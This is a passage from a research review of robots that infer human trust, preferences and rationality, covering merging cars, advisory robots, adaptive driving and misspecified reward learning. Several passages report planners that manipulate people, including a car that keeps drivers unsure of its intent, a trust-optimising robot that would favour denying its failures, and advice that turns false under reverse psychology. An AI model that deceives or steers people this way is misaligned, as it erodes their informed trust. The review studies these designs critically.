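*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., July 2026) describes a controller for a car that repeatedly merges into a human driver's lane. The controller estimates the driver's belief about the car and her current strategy. The belief, φ, runs from 0 (the car will push in) to 1 (it will give way) and changes slowly from one merge to the next. The strategy is a set of weights on goals such as making progress and avoiding a collision, and it can change within seconds. A driver who expects the car to give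 way will probably put more weight on progress.

The controller keeps 20 guesses about her belief and, for each of them, 50 guesses about her strategy. It updates them in two steps:

1. It gives more weight to strategies that make her recent steering and acceleration likely under a noisy-choice model.
2. It gives more weight to beliefs whose strategies fit well, and to beliefs that fit what she has just seen the car do. If the car has cut in sharply, for example, she probably expects it to push in again.

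If a robot inferring the driver's preferences treated the weights as fixed, it might conclude that she had always been in a hurry, when she had only learned that she could get away with not slowing down.

To choose a path, the controller simulates 100 sequences of actions and rejects those with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. It scores the rest by the belief they would leave the driver with:

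cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × φ²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

H is the driver's uncertainty in bits, which is 1 when φ is 0.5 and 0 when she is sure either way. The number β sets the balance between the two costs.

| Driver's belief | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probably gives way (φ = 0.9) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Could do either (φ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
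| Probably pushes in (φ = 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.28 |

With β at 1, the car tries to be unpredictable to the driver, and with β at 0 it tries to be predictable and accommodating. A third version switches to the influence setting (β = 1) if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ is above 0.7, and returns to the trust setting (β = 0) once neither is true. No version estimates how much the driver trusts the car. The "trust cost" mainly measures predictability, which Mun and colleagues assume will lead to trust.

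They tested the three versions with 30 people in a driving simulator. Each person went through 20 merges with each version, in varying order, and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Version | Median trust | Median comfort | Driver's progress along the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and yielding | 5 | 5 | Highest, and rose over the 20 merges |
| Influence-seeking | 2 | 2 | Lower |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | Lower, with no significant difference from the influence-seeking car |

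Drivers learned to exploit the yielding car, and they trusted it most. The switching car held them back about as well as the influence-seeking one and earned significantly more trust. But its median rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale, so switching limited the damage to trust rather than preventing it. The trust question covered only whether the car would behave safely, and a driver could agree that it would because she knew she could always force it to back off.

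The study did not test a predictable car that refuses to yield. Mun and colleagues tried one in simulation, and the simulated drivers took advantage of it as much as they did of the yielding car. They concluded that predictability matters more than whether the driver expects the car to yield. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever they stayed sure of what the car would do, so this result follows largely from the programming. Human drivers might well yield to a car that they know will not yield to them, and trust it more than one they cannot predict.

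The researchers also use the word "exploit" for this, but on most roads a car changing lanes has to give way, so a driver who keeps her speed may simply be using her right of way.

Exploitation is hard to identify in data from real roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo self-driving car with 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of another human. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human drivers, and the difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

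Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo may be taking advantage of a car that will not resist, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues cannot tell which, and add that the Waymo may itself encourage cut-ins by leaving more room ahead. Two of their other findings are evidence against recklessness. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), and the typical car that cut in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing at that moment.

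### Performing well, being trusted and steering the person

These planners try to do the task well, be trusted, and steer what the person does, and these aims can conflict. The first two led to different behaviour in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where the robot would probably drop the wine glass. When the planner maximised the team's score, the robot dropped bottles to make a trusting person more careful. When it maximised trust, the robot reached for the glass first, because the person would probably stop it and so would not see it fail.

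A planner that optimises only for trust may also learn to deny the robot's failures. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used an experiment with people to estimate how a delivery robot's responses to failure affect their trust. A long explanation was best at repairing low trust, but denial was best at preventing a loss of trust after a failure. The researchers plan to use the model to find the best policy for managing trust. If that policy optimises only for trust, it will favour denial whenever trust is high.

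Steering can help or harm the person, depending on whose reward the robot maximises. In the table-clearing task, the person and the robot share a score, so she benefits when the robot persuades her to let it clear the glass. In Sagheb and colleagues' driving experiment, the car earned rewards for slowing people down, while the people earned rewards for making progress, so the car could succeed only at their expense. Whether a robot should influence people this way is a separate, ethical question.

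A designer can measure how much a robot is steering a person's trust by planning the task again with that trust held fixed and comparing the two plans. For the table-clearing robot that never fails, only the order of the objects changes. For the robot that assumes reverse psychology, when trust is slightly above 0.5, the advice changes from true to false.

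## Experiments on whether adapting to preferences raises trust

People might trust a robot more once it has learned what they want, or they might find its changing behaviour harder to predict. Researchers test this by comparing a robot that adapts with one that does not. The result depends heavily on how the non-adaptive robot behaves, because almost any adaptation will look good next to behaviour that most people dislike.

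### Three robots in the shield task

Bhat and Shi made this comparison in their simulated search mission, where a robot advised people whether to use the shield. Participants had 25 minutes to search the 40 sites, 23 of which contained a threat. A drone reported the chance of a threat at each site before the robot gave its advice. Participants lost 5 points of health if they met a gunman without the shield.

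Each participant completed three missions, each with a different robot:

- The non-learner assumed that the participant weighed health and time exactly as it did.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights but used them only to predict the participant's trust and choices. It still planned its advice with its own fixed weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and planned its advice with them.

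The non-adaptive learner is a useful control because it separates the effect of learning someone's preferences from the effect of acting on them. Participants did not know which robot they had, and the researchers varied the order.

Bhat and Shi ran the experiment with two groups of students. For the group of 24, the robots started with an uninformed prior, which treated every health weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the group of 30, the robots started with an informed prior, which the researchers had fitted to people's choices in their 2022 study.

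| Measure | Prior | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Uninformed | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| | Informed | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | Uninformed | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| | Informed | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Advice accepted (out of 40) | Uninformed | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| | Informed | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
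| Intention to rely (seven-point scale) | Uninformed | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| | Informed | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | Uninformed | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| | Informed | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

With the uninformed prior, people trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than either of the other robots. Trust in it was 0.23 higher than in the non-learner, a little more than one standard deviation. By the end of the mission the gap had grown, with trust at 0.64 for the adaptive learner, 0.35 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.33 for the non-learner. Participants also found the mission less frustrating with the adaptive learner and felt they had performed better.

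Participants did not perform significantly better with the adaptive learner. Bhat and Shi measured performance as the percentage of health and time left at the end, weighted by how much the participant had said each mattered. Someone who gave health a weight of 0.8 and finished with 70% of her health and 20% of her time would score (0.8 × 70) + (0.2 × 20) = 60. Since participants made similar choices with all three robots, the adaptive learner's main advantage was that it more often recommended what they would have done anyway.

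People trusted the non-adaptive learner hardly more than the non-learner. Learning people's preferences therefore did little to raise trust unless the robot also acted on them.

With the informed prior, people trusted the three robots almost equally. The only significant difference was that they intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. Bajcsy and colleagues' participants likewise found a robot arm that learned from their pushes no easier to anticipate than one that did not learn. However, Bhat and Shi tested seven measures in this experiment. If the measures were independent and there were no real differences between the robots, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be 30%. The drop in intended reliance should be replicated before designers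 worry about it.

### How much the default weights mattered

Part of the gain in the 24-person experiment came from correcting a poor default weighting. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that the uninformed prior also set the weights for the two robots that did not adapt. Its mean is 0.5, so those robots weighed health and time equally, while most people in this task cared more about health.

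Equal weights may sound neutral, but they can lead to extreme advice. With equal penalties for an injury and for the shield's delay, as in Bhat and colleagues' simulations, a robot with a health weight of h gains from the shield only if

chance of a threat > (1 − h) / h

With a health weight of 0.8, the shield is worth using when the chance of a threat is above 25%, and with a weight of 0.6, when it is above 67%. With a weight of 0.5, the chance would have to be above 100%, so the shield is never worth the delay. If the penalties were similar in the experiment with people, the adaptive learner was compared with robots for which the shield was rarely worth recommending, although more than half of the sites contained a threat.

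Robots with fixed weights earned much more trust when those weights were sensible. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in the 30-person experiment and 0.42 in the 24-person one. This difference of 0.31 is larger than the adaptive learner's 0.23 gain over the non-learner from learning during the mission. The two experiments had different participants, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little, but using data about earlier users may raise trust as much as learning about the current user.

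The adaptive learner with the uninformed prior also earned less trust than the non-learner with the informed prior (0.65 against 0.73), even though people accepted about 36 pieces of advice from each. It may have lost trust early on, since it began with equal weights and had to make some unwelcome recommendations before it could learn. The two groups of people may also have differed in how readily they trusted robots.

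An average of people's preferences is a good default only where people largely agree. It might suit neither the hurried nor the cautious operator of the robot in the city. Bhat and Shi acknowledge that their participants were fairly alike. They expect personalisation to be more useful in a more varied population or in tasks where preferences are more evenly divided, but they did not test either case.

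These results also come from fewer people than the three publications might suggest. Bhat and colleagues reported the 24-person experiment again in 2024, with identical figures. The 2023 report covers 12 people, who also trusted the adaptive learner most, but data collection was still under way and those 12 may be among the 24. The three publications therefore provide at most two independent confirmations.

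### When a mismatch costs trust

Bhat and colleagues used simulations to examine when a robot loses trust because its reward weights differ from those of the person it advises. They paired simulated people and robots with many combinations of health weights and recorded trust at the end of a mission. Threats were present at 30% of the sites in one set of missions and 70% in another.

Trust could fall very low when a risk-taking robot advised a cautious person, or the other way round. These mismatches reduced trust more when threats were common. Even a robot with the wrong weights could remain well trusted when threats were rare.

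This result follows largely from how the model defines success, under which hurried and cautious people disagree about advice only when there is a threat. A mission with more threats therefore gives a mismatched robot more chances to lose someone's trust.

The researchers also compared an adaptive robot with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. Adapting made no clear difference to simulated people with a health weight below 0.5, because the fixed robot already recommended what they wanted. Adapting did help those with a weight above 0.5, especially when threats were common.

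Matching weights did not guarantee trust either. When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low. The robot chose the advice with the best expected reward, but the person judged the advice by what actually happened.

Suppose both give health a weight of 0.95. By the formula above, the robot recommends the shield whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5%. The drone in the simulation typically reported about 10% for an empty building, so the robot would recommend the shield almost everywhere. If only 30% of the sites contain a threat, the person finds that the shield was unnecessary at the other 70%. In the Beta model of trust, if each failure counts twice as much as a success, her trust would settle at

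(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2) = 0.18

If 70% of the sites had threats, her trust would settle at 0.54. The robot's advice follows her preferences in both cases, but she sees it justified more often in this one.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better to compromise with an extremely cautious person than to align with them completely. Another possibility is to help people judge the robot's advice by what it knew at the time. In the experiment with people, the trust-rating screen showed the drone's original estimate next to the outcome, which may have made participants more forgiving than the simulated people.

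The experiment's results match the simulation's high-risk results, and the experiment was also high-risk, with threats at 57.5% of its sites. It had no low-risk condition, so it did not test whether people really care less about a mismatch when little can go wrong.

### Matching the way people drive

Self-driving cars seem a natural place to personalise behaviour, because people differ in how close they like to get to other traffic and how sharply they brake. Natarajan, Akash and Misu (2022), in *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences*, studied cars that adapt their driving to the user. According to Bhat and colleagues, users trusted a car more when it continuously adjusted its driving style to their changing preferences.

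A car that copies its user's own driving may be less successful. *Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust towards Automated Vehicles* compared careful and aggressive automated cars, and found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted the careful cars more. The drivers' own style still made some difference, since aggressive drivers trusted the aggressive cars more than careful drivers did.

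For example, careful drivers might rate their trust in a careful car at 5 and in an aggressive car at 3, while aggressive drivers might rate the same cars 5 and 4. If every car copied its user's driving style, careful drivers would report 5 and aggressive drivers 4. If every car drove carefully, both groups would report 5. Personalisation would therefore lower average trust, even though driving style and trust are related.

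*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) also found little support for copying a passenger's own driving style. In this simulator study of how cars position themselves within their lane, only some participants preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a passive style that adjusted to the surrounding traffic, which a car can do without learning anything about its passenger.

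Participants in that study also had trouble telling the styles apart. This fits an earlier suggestion that people want a car to drive the way they believe they drive, even if they actually drive differently. If so, a car that learned from recordings of someone's driving would be using the wrong evidence. It would do better to ask the person to compare rides, as Bıyık and colleagues' robots asked people to compare motions.

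Preferences may also change as people get used to automation. The same study notes that passengers who come to trust self-driving cars may become comfortable with more aggressive driving. If so, a car that learned their preferences on the first day would eventually be too timid for them. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, still treat it as an open question whether the style people choose for an automated car matches their own driving.

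### Following a preference or trying to change it

Sometimes a robot has a better way to do a task than the one the person prefers. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tested a robot arm that tries to steer the person toward the better way, but follows their preference if they insist.

Participants used a joystick to direct the arm towards one of two bottles on a table. The joystick only signalled what they wanted, and the robot decided how to move. The researchers asked each participant which bottle they would like to take first, then gave the other bottle a score of 11 points instead of 10. The difference represented situations where the preferred bottle might be too heavy or harder to grasp.

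The robot estimated which bottle the person was aiming for and how adaptable she was, meaning how likely she was to switch to the robot's goal after noticing where it was heading. The robot lost up to 0.32 points for each step it appeared to pursue a different goal from hers. Since the better bottle was worth only one extra point, insisting on it gave the robot a net gain if she switched within about three steps. If she kept pushing the joystick towards her original choice, the robot lowered its estimate of her adaptability and eventually complied.

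Nikolaidis and colleagues divided 51 people into three groups. One group worked with this mutually adapting robot, the second with a robot that always followed the person's choice, and the third with a robot that always went to the higher-scoring bottle. Each person did the task three times.

Of the 16 people with the mutually adapting robot, 12 switched to the higher-scoring bottle at least once, and 9 took it in the final round. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Of the 17 people whose robot always followed them, 15 kept their original choice every time. The mutually adapting robot therefore scored significantly better than the one that always followed its user, though worse than the robot that ignored its user.

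In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the obedient robot received the highest trust ratings. The mutually adapting robot's average of 3.94 on a five-point scale was not significantly lower, and people trusted it significantly more than the robot that ignored them (p = 0.010). The paper presents mutual adaptation as a good compromise between trust and performance. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) likewise reports better performance and comparable trust with mutual adaptation across experiments on carrying objects together, moving past each other and joystick control.

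However, "not significantly lower" is weak evidence that people trusted the two adaptive robots equally. The 3.94 rating had a standard error of 0.18. If the other group's ratings varied as much, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of half a point.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also told the two groups with adaptive robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They do not mention giving this warning to the people whose robot always ignored them. Those people may have concluded that the robot was broken, which would have lowered their trust for reasons that have little to do with adaptation.

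The stakes were low as well. Participants had no strong reason to want one bottle before the other, and the higher score was an assumption in the robot's program that they could not observe. People would probably be less willing to let a wheelchair take a different route from the one they wanted, or to forgive an attempt to change their route.

### Preferred tasks and the amount of work

People can also have preferences about which jobs they get. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) had a robot assign work in a team that fetched and assembled Lego kits. The team was a participant, an experimenter and a robot that could only fetch.

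Eighteen people first told the robot whether they preferred fetching or building, and 14 chose building. They then worked under three schedules in random order. One gave them at most one task of the kind they disliked, another ignored their preference, and the third gave them at most one task of the kind they liked.

Afterwards, participants said they would most like to work again with a robot that used their preferences, less with one that did not know them, and least with one that assigned the opposite of what they preferred (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Gombolay and colleagues also had participants rate 21 statements after each schedule, including "the robot was trustworthy" and "the robot worker and I trust each other", but these results were less clear. The only direct difference between schedules that the researchers report is that people felt more liked by the robot that ignored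 their preference than by the one that went against it.

Differences in workload may have hidden an effect of following preferences. Participants averaged 448 seconds of work when the robot went against their preferences, 373 when it followed them and 345 when it ignored them. People with more work tended to rate the team better, which unintentionally favoured the schedule that went against their preferences.

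A further experiment with 18 people therefore varied preferences and workload separately. Each participant worked under all four combinations of preferred or disliked tasks and a full or half-empty schedule. Both preferred tasks and a fuller schedule improved people's ratings of the robot and the team. With a full schedule of preferred tasks, people also felt more strongly that the team had finished as fast as possible, though all four schedules took about the same time.

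It is unclear whether preference or workload raised trust. In the table of results, workload has a significant effect on responses to both trust statements, and preference has none. But according to the text, preference had 12 significant effects and workload had 10, while the table shows 10 for preference and 12 for workload. If the researchers accidentally swapped the column headings, preference raised trust and workload did not.

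The experiments also provide limited evidence about preferences and efficiency. Gombolay and colleagues deliberately chose schedules of about equal length, so following a preference never slowed the team down. Their advice not to leave people idle just to give them favourite tasks is reasonable, but they did not measure how much delay people would accept to do work they enjoy.

### Responding to mood and talking about values

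Some robots adapt to a person without learning any lasting preferences. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, March 2026) reports a pilot study in which people solved a detective puzzle with a small talking robot. They had to identify a thief among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions, then work out from technical logs where the thief had taken a missing machine.

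One version of the robot inferred from the conversation whether the person was frustrated or stuck, and offered encouragement and help. The other gave short answers and brief check-ins. Both ran without a hidden human operator, so participants experienced the delays and misheard words of a real system.

In the main analysis of 24 people, the responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 on one trust questionnaire and the neutral one scored 39. On another, the scores were 77 and 59. After adjusting for people's attitudes to robots and whether they were native English speakers, the differences were 16 and 14 points. Overall accuracy on the puzzle was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, not a significant difference.

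Heron and Lau excluded five of the original 29 people because speech recognition failed in more than 60% of their exchanges with the robot. With everyone included, the estimated benefit fell to about 7 points on each questionnaire, and the range of plausible values included zero. The exclusion is understandable, since the robot could not respond to speech it failed to recognise, but the larger figure does not apply to users whose accents the software handles badly, and they would still have to work with the robot. Heron and Lau also point out that the robot's behaviour could have influenced how well communication worked, so the exclusion may have inflated the effect.

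The study does not show that adaptation itself raised trust. The responsive robot encouraged people in 36% of exchanges and expressed empathy in 13%, while the neutral robot did neither. The responsive robot also gave useful guidance more often (84% of exchanges against 68%). A robot that was equally friendly and helpful to everyone, without inferring anyone's mood, might have earned as much trust. Comparing the responsive robot with such a robot would isolate the effect of adaptation.

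Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (October 2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, tested whether merely seeming to understand human values makes a robot more influential. Seventeen people matched keywords to sets of images alongside two robotic heads, neither of which learned anything about the participants. One robot related the pictures to human experience, for example by remarking how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you, while the other described visual details such as pastel colours.

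Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the value-aware robot, and they rated it as more loyal. They did not follow it significantly more often than the other robot. When only the value-aware robot disagreed with their first choice of keyword, they changed their answer in 2.8% of cases, compared with 1.0% when only the other robot disagreed. When both disagreed, they changed it in 23% of cases.

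The percentages correspond to only 3 changes in 106 cases for the value-aware robot and 1 in 98 for the other, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between the robots unless it was large. Pusceddu and colleagues also measured whether people followed the robots, not whether they trusted them. Two robots that agree can sway someone who trusts neither, because she is outnumbered.

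### The experiments compared

The following table leaves out studies in which people only reported which driving style they preferred or trusted. Most of the listed experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of meeting the robot, so they cannot show whether a gain in trust lasts through months of use. By then, people would have become familiar with a non-adaptive robot, and an adaptive one would have had longer to learn.

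| Study | Setting | People | What the robot adapted | Effect on trust | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and Shi, uninformed prior | Simulated search of 40 sites | 24, each with all three robots | Weights on health and time | Higher: 0.65, against 0.42 and 0.45 | No significant difference |
| Bhat and Shi, informed prior | Same | 30, each with all three robots | Same | No significant difference, but lower intention to rely than with the non-learner | No significant difference |
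| Nikolaidis and colleagues | Directing a robot arm by joystick | 51, in three groups | Which bottle to take | Mutual adaptation beat ignoring the person and did not differ significantly from always obeying | Best when the robot ignored the person, worst when it always obeyed |
| Gombolay and colleagues, preferences only | Fetching and building Lego kits | 18, each with all three schedules | Type of task assigned | No direct difference reported on the trust statements | Schedule length held about equal |
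| Gombolay and colleagues, preferences and workload | Same | 18, each with all four schedules | Type of task assigned, with workload varied separately | Unclear, because the table and text conflict | Schedule length held about equal |
| Heron and Lau | Solving a puzzle with a talking robot | 24 in the main analysis, 29 in total | Encouragement and help, based on inferred mood and progress | Higher by 14 to 16 points out of 100, but uncertain with all 29 people | No significant difference |
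| Pusceddu and colleagues | Matching keywords to images with two robots | 17, each with both robots | Nothing, since one robot only talked about human values | Trust not measured; no significant difference in how often people followed each robot | Not measured |

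## Wrong inferences and how people can find them

A robot that adapts to the wrong preference can be worse than one that never adapts, because it may change behaviour that already suited the person. Most of the experiments above left little room for such mistakes, since the researchers chose the features that mattered and made sure the robot could represent them. In everyday use, a robot may misread the reason for an interruption or be unable to represent a feature the person cares about. It may also misjudge how carefully the person chooses, or keep acting on preferences they no longer have.

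### Interruptions with other causes

Floyd and colleagues' robot counts every interruption as a complaint about its driving, even if the operator just wants it to go somewhere else. Suppose she dislikes only 5% of its runs but redirects it during 40% of the others because her mission keeps changing, so that she interrupts 43% of runs in all. The robot's trust total would then fall to −5 before reaching +5 in about 20% of trials, compared with about one in 2.5 million if her goals didn't change. When the total reached −5, the robot would abandon driving that she likes, and its search never returns to a behaviour it has rejected.

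This problem could not appear in the simulations, because the simulated operators never changed their goals. Floyd and colleagues suggest that a later version should reason about the operator's current goal and not count a change of goal against the robot's driving. If the operator's next command repeats the destination, she probably disliked how the robot was getting there, whereas a new destination suggests that she has changed her mind. But she might also redirect the robot because it was so slow that the first errand had become pointless. It would therefore be safer to give these interruptions a low weight than to ignore them.

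### Missing features

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup towards a laptop, and someone pushes the arm up and away from the laptop. The robot's reward function covers only the height of the arm and the length of its path. The corrected path is higher than the planned one, so the update raises the weight on height. The robot now carries the cup high across the whole table, and may still pass over the laptop.

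Keeping a probability for every set of weights does not prevent this. The probabilities always add to 1, so the robot only compares the sets with one another and favours the least bad explanation, even if none is good. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for a robot to detect when it cannot explain what a person did. Designers usually fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but this robot estimates it from the person's behaviour. If that behaviour looks almost random under every set of weights, β comes out low for all of them, and the robot is probably missing a feature.

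The full calculation is too slow while someone is holding the arm, so the robot uses a shortcut based on effort. For each feature, it works out the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push:

β = k / (2 × m × (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here |u| is the strength of the actual push, |u*| is the strength of the smallest one, k is the number of independent directions a push can have, and m sets how much people mind the effort. If k is 2, m is 1, and the person pushes with 1 unit of force upwards and 3 units sideways, away from the laptop, then |u|² is 10. A push of 1 unit straight up would have raised the arm just as much, so |u*|² is 1 and β is 0.11. If she had pushed only 0.5 units sideways, β would be 4. The large sideways push suggests that she wanted something other than height.

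To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push the arm for known reasons and recorded the values of β when the robot did and did not have the relevant feature. The robot uses these data to estimate p, the probability that its features explain a new push, and then learns in proportion:

w_new = w_old + α × p × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

If the ordinary update would have raised the weight on height by 0.3, a robot with p at 10% raises it by only 0.03.

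Another 12 people tested the method on four tasks in which the robot carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the feature people were correcting, the new method reduced false learning, leaving the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour than ordinary learning did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. However, the researchers had calibrated the new method partly on pushes that corrected the cup's height and angle, so it may be worse at recognising other kinds of correction.

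Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not feel that the robot understood the task significantly better. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push still does not do what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification when it cannot explain that person's actions. The person could then tell it about the laptop, although someone would still have to add the laptop to its reward function.

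The method can also miss the problem when a known feature happens to fit people's movements. In a separate test, 12 people guided the arm through a whole movement while keeping the cup away from their bodies, which was not one of the robot's features. From one starting position, the robot correctly detected that its features could not explain their movements. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those people were avoiding the laptop. More varied demonstrations would help separate the two explanations. Adding features may make such mistakes harder to detect, since a robot with many features can nearly always find one that fits. The robot also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

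### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A robot can have all the right features and still learn the wrong weights if it overestimates how carefully people choose. In the earlier example, a hurried person prefers motion A by 2 points and a cautious person prefers motion B by 2 points. Suppose a hurried person is distracted, so her true β is 0.5 and she picks B by mistake 27% of the time. One such mistake makes the robot 73% sure that she is cautious if it knows her β, but 98% sure if it assumes β is 2.

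A β that is too high can also change which weights look best when some questions involve larger differences in reward than others. One mistaken answer to a question with a large difference may then outweigh several careful answers to questions with small differences.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, showed why overestimating β is especially harmful. If a person's choice gives her L points less than her best option, then

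P(choice | her true weights) ≤ exp(−β × L)

The higher the β the robot assumes, the faster a person's mistake moves its estimate away from her true weights. Underestimating β makes the robot less sure of its conclusions, but it did less harm in simulations than overestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side.

A designer can also measure β by telling a person which goal to pursue and observing how well she pursues it. Ghosal and colleagues report that this calibration improved learning in simulations and in a study with people, even when people's errors did not follow the noisy-choice model. Their procedure took 20 pieces of feedback, four times as many as the robot then used to learn the reward. They acknowledge that they chose it for simplicity rather than practicality. A designer may need a separate β for each type of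 signal, since most people find it easier to compare two motions than to demonstrate one with a robot arm.

No value of β fully describes someone who makes the same mistake every time. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a person who looks only a few steps ahead. She heads for a small reward nearby because she does not see the larger one further away, and a robot that assumes her choices are noisy concludes that she values the two about equally. In their simulations, learning suffered far more from using the wrong model of the person than from differences between kinds of irrationality. A robot could learn well from a short-sighted person if it knew she was short-sighted.

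How wrong the weights can become when the model is only slightly wrong is a matter of dispute. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the error can be very large. Their proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects, except that she deviates on precisely the actions the robot happens to observe. They consider this unlikely in practice and also proved a more encouraging result:

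expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how much her choice probabilities differ from those the robot expects, and c measures how sharply the probability of a choice peaks around particular weights. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The result requires, roughly, that once increasing a weight makes an option less attractive, increasing it further does not make the option attractive again. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate this condition.

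They also collected data from 10 people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then gradually changed the robot's assumptions about how people play from near-perfect play to this imitation. The robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as its assumptions became more realistic. This supports the encouraging result, but the robot had to infer only one number, and the researchers treated the imitation as the true human behaviour.

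Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that even very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues measured the distance between weights rather than the difference in what a robot would do with them. For example, safety weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are close, but if safety is the only feature, one makes the robot seek safety and the other makes it avoid safety. Skalse and Abate instead used a measure of error that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

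Their analysis assumes that the robot observes the person's whole policy, including how often she would choose each action in every situation. A wrong β would then be harmless in the noisy-choice model, because the robot would misjudge only the overall size of the weights. Ghosal and colleagues' robots had only five pieces of feedback and could mistake a slip for a preference. More data can therefore correct some errors in β, but it can't correct a robot's mistaken belief that a short-sighted person looks far ahead.

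*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who misjudge what they see. In one example, a person evaluating computer code overlooks a security flaw, so her feedback treats the code as safe. The paper shows that a learner can sometimes still recover her true objective if it knows how she forms her beliefs. By the same reasoning, if an operator lets a robot carry on because she has not seen it hit a traffic cone, the robot would need to know where she was looking to infer what she wants.

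### Preferences that change

A person's preferences may change because of new experience, different circumstances, or the robot's behaviour. The usual Bayesian update assumes that all her choices reflect the same weights, so the more evidence the robot has collected, the longer it takes to detect a change.

A robot can adapt faster by discounting old evidence. Before each update, it raises the old probabilities to a power d between 0 and 1, which brings them closer together:

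new P(w) ∝ P(choice | w) × (old P(w))^d

Suppose the robot has seen someone choose the hurried person's motion, A, ten times in a row. The table shows what happens next, with β at 1, if she becomes cautious or if she picks B once by mistake.

| Discount d | Choices of B before the robot is at least 75% sure she is now cautious | Probability of "hurried" after one mistaken B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 11 | Over 99.99% |
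| 0.8 | 4 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |

With d at 0.5, the robot detects a real change after two choices, but one slip leaves it completely unsure. A hurried person with a β of 1 slips about once in every eight choices, so the robot would keep changing its behaviour for no good reason. That could make it harder to predict, and Bhat and Shi suggested that this was why people intended to rely less on their adaptive robot. The robot would also have to keep asking questions to replace the evidence it had discounted.

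Discounting old evidence is the wrong remedy if the person's preferences depend predictably on the situation, like those of the operator who wants caution only when the robot carries hazardous material. A robot that discounts would have to relearn the preference every time the load changed, whereas one with a feature for the load could learn it once.

Floyd and colleagues' robot could not fully adapt when its operator's preferences changed, because it never retried a behaviour it had rejected, even one that would suit the new preferences.

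Preferences can even change while someone is teaching the robot. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes an experiment in which one of 10 participants changed preferences several times in a session of at most 12 questions. The researchers could not tell when that person's robot was ready to use.

### Showing people what the robot has inferred

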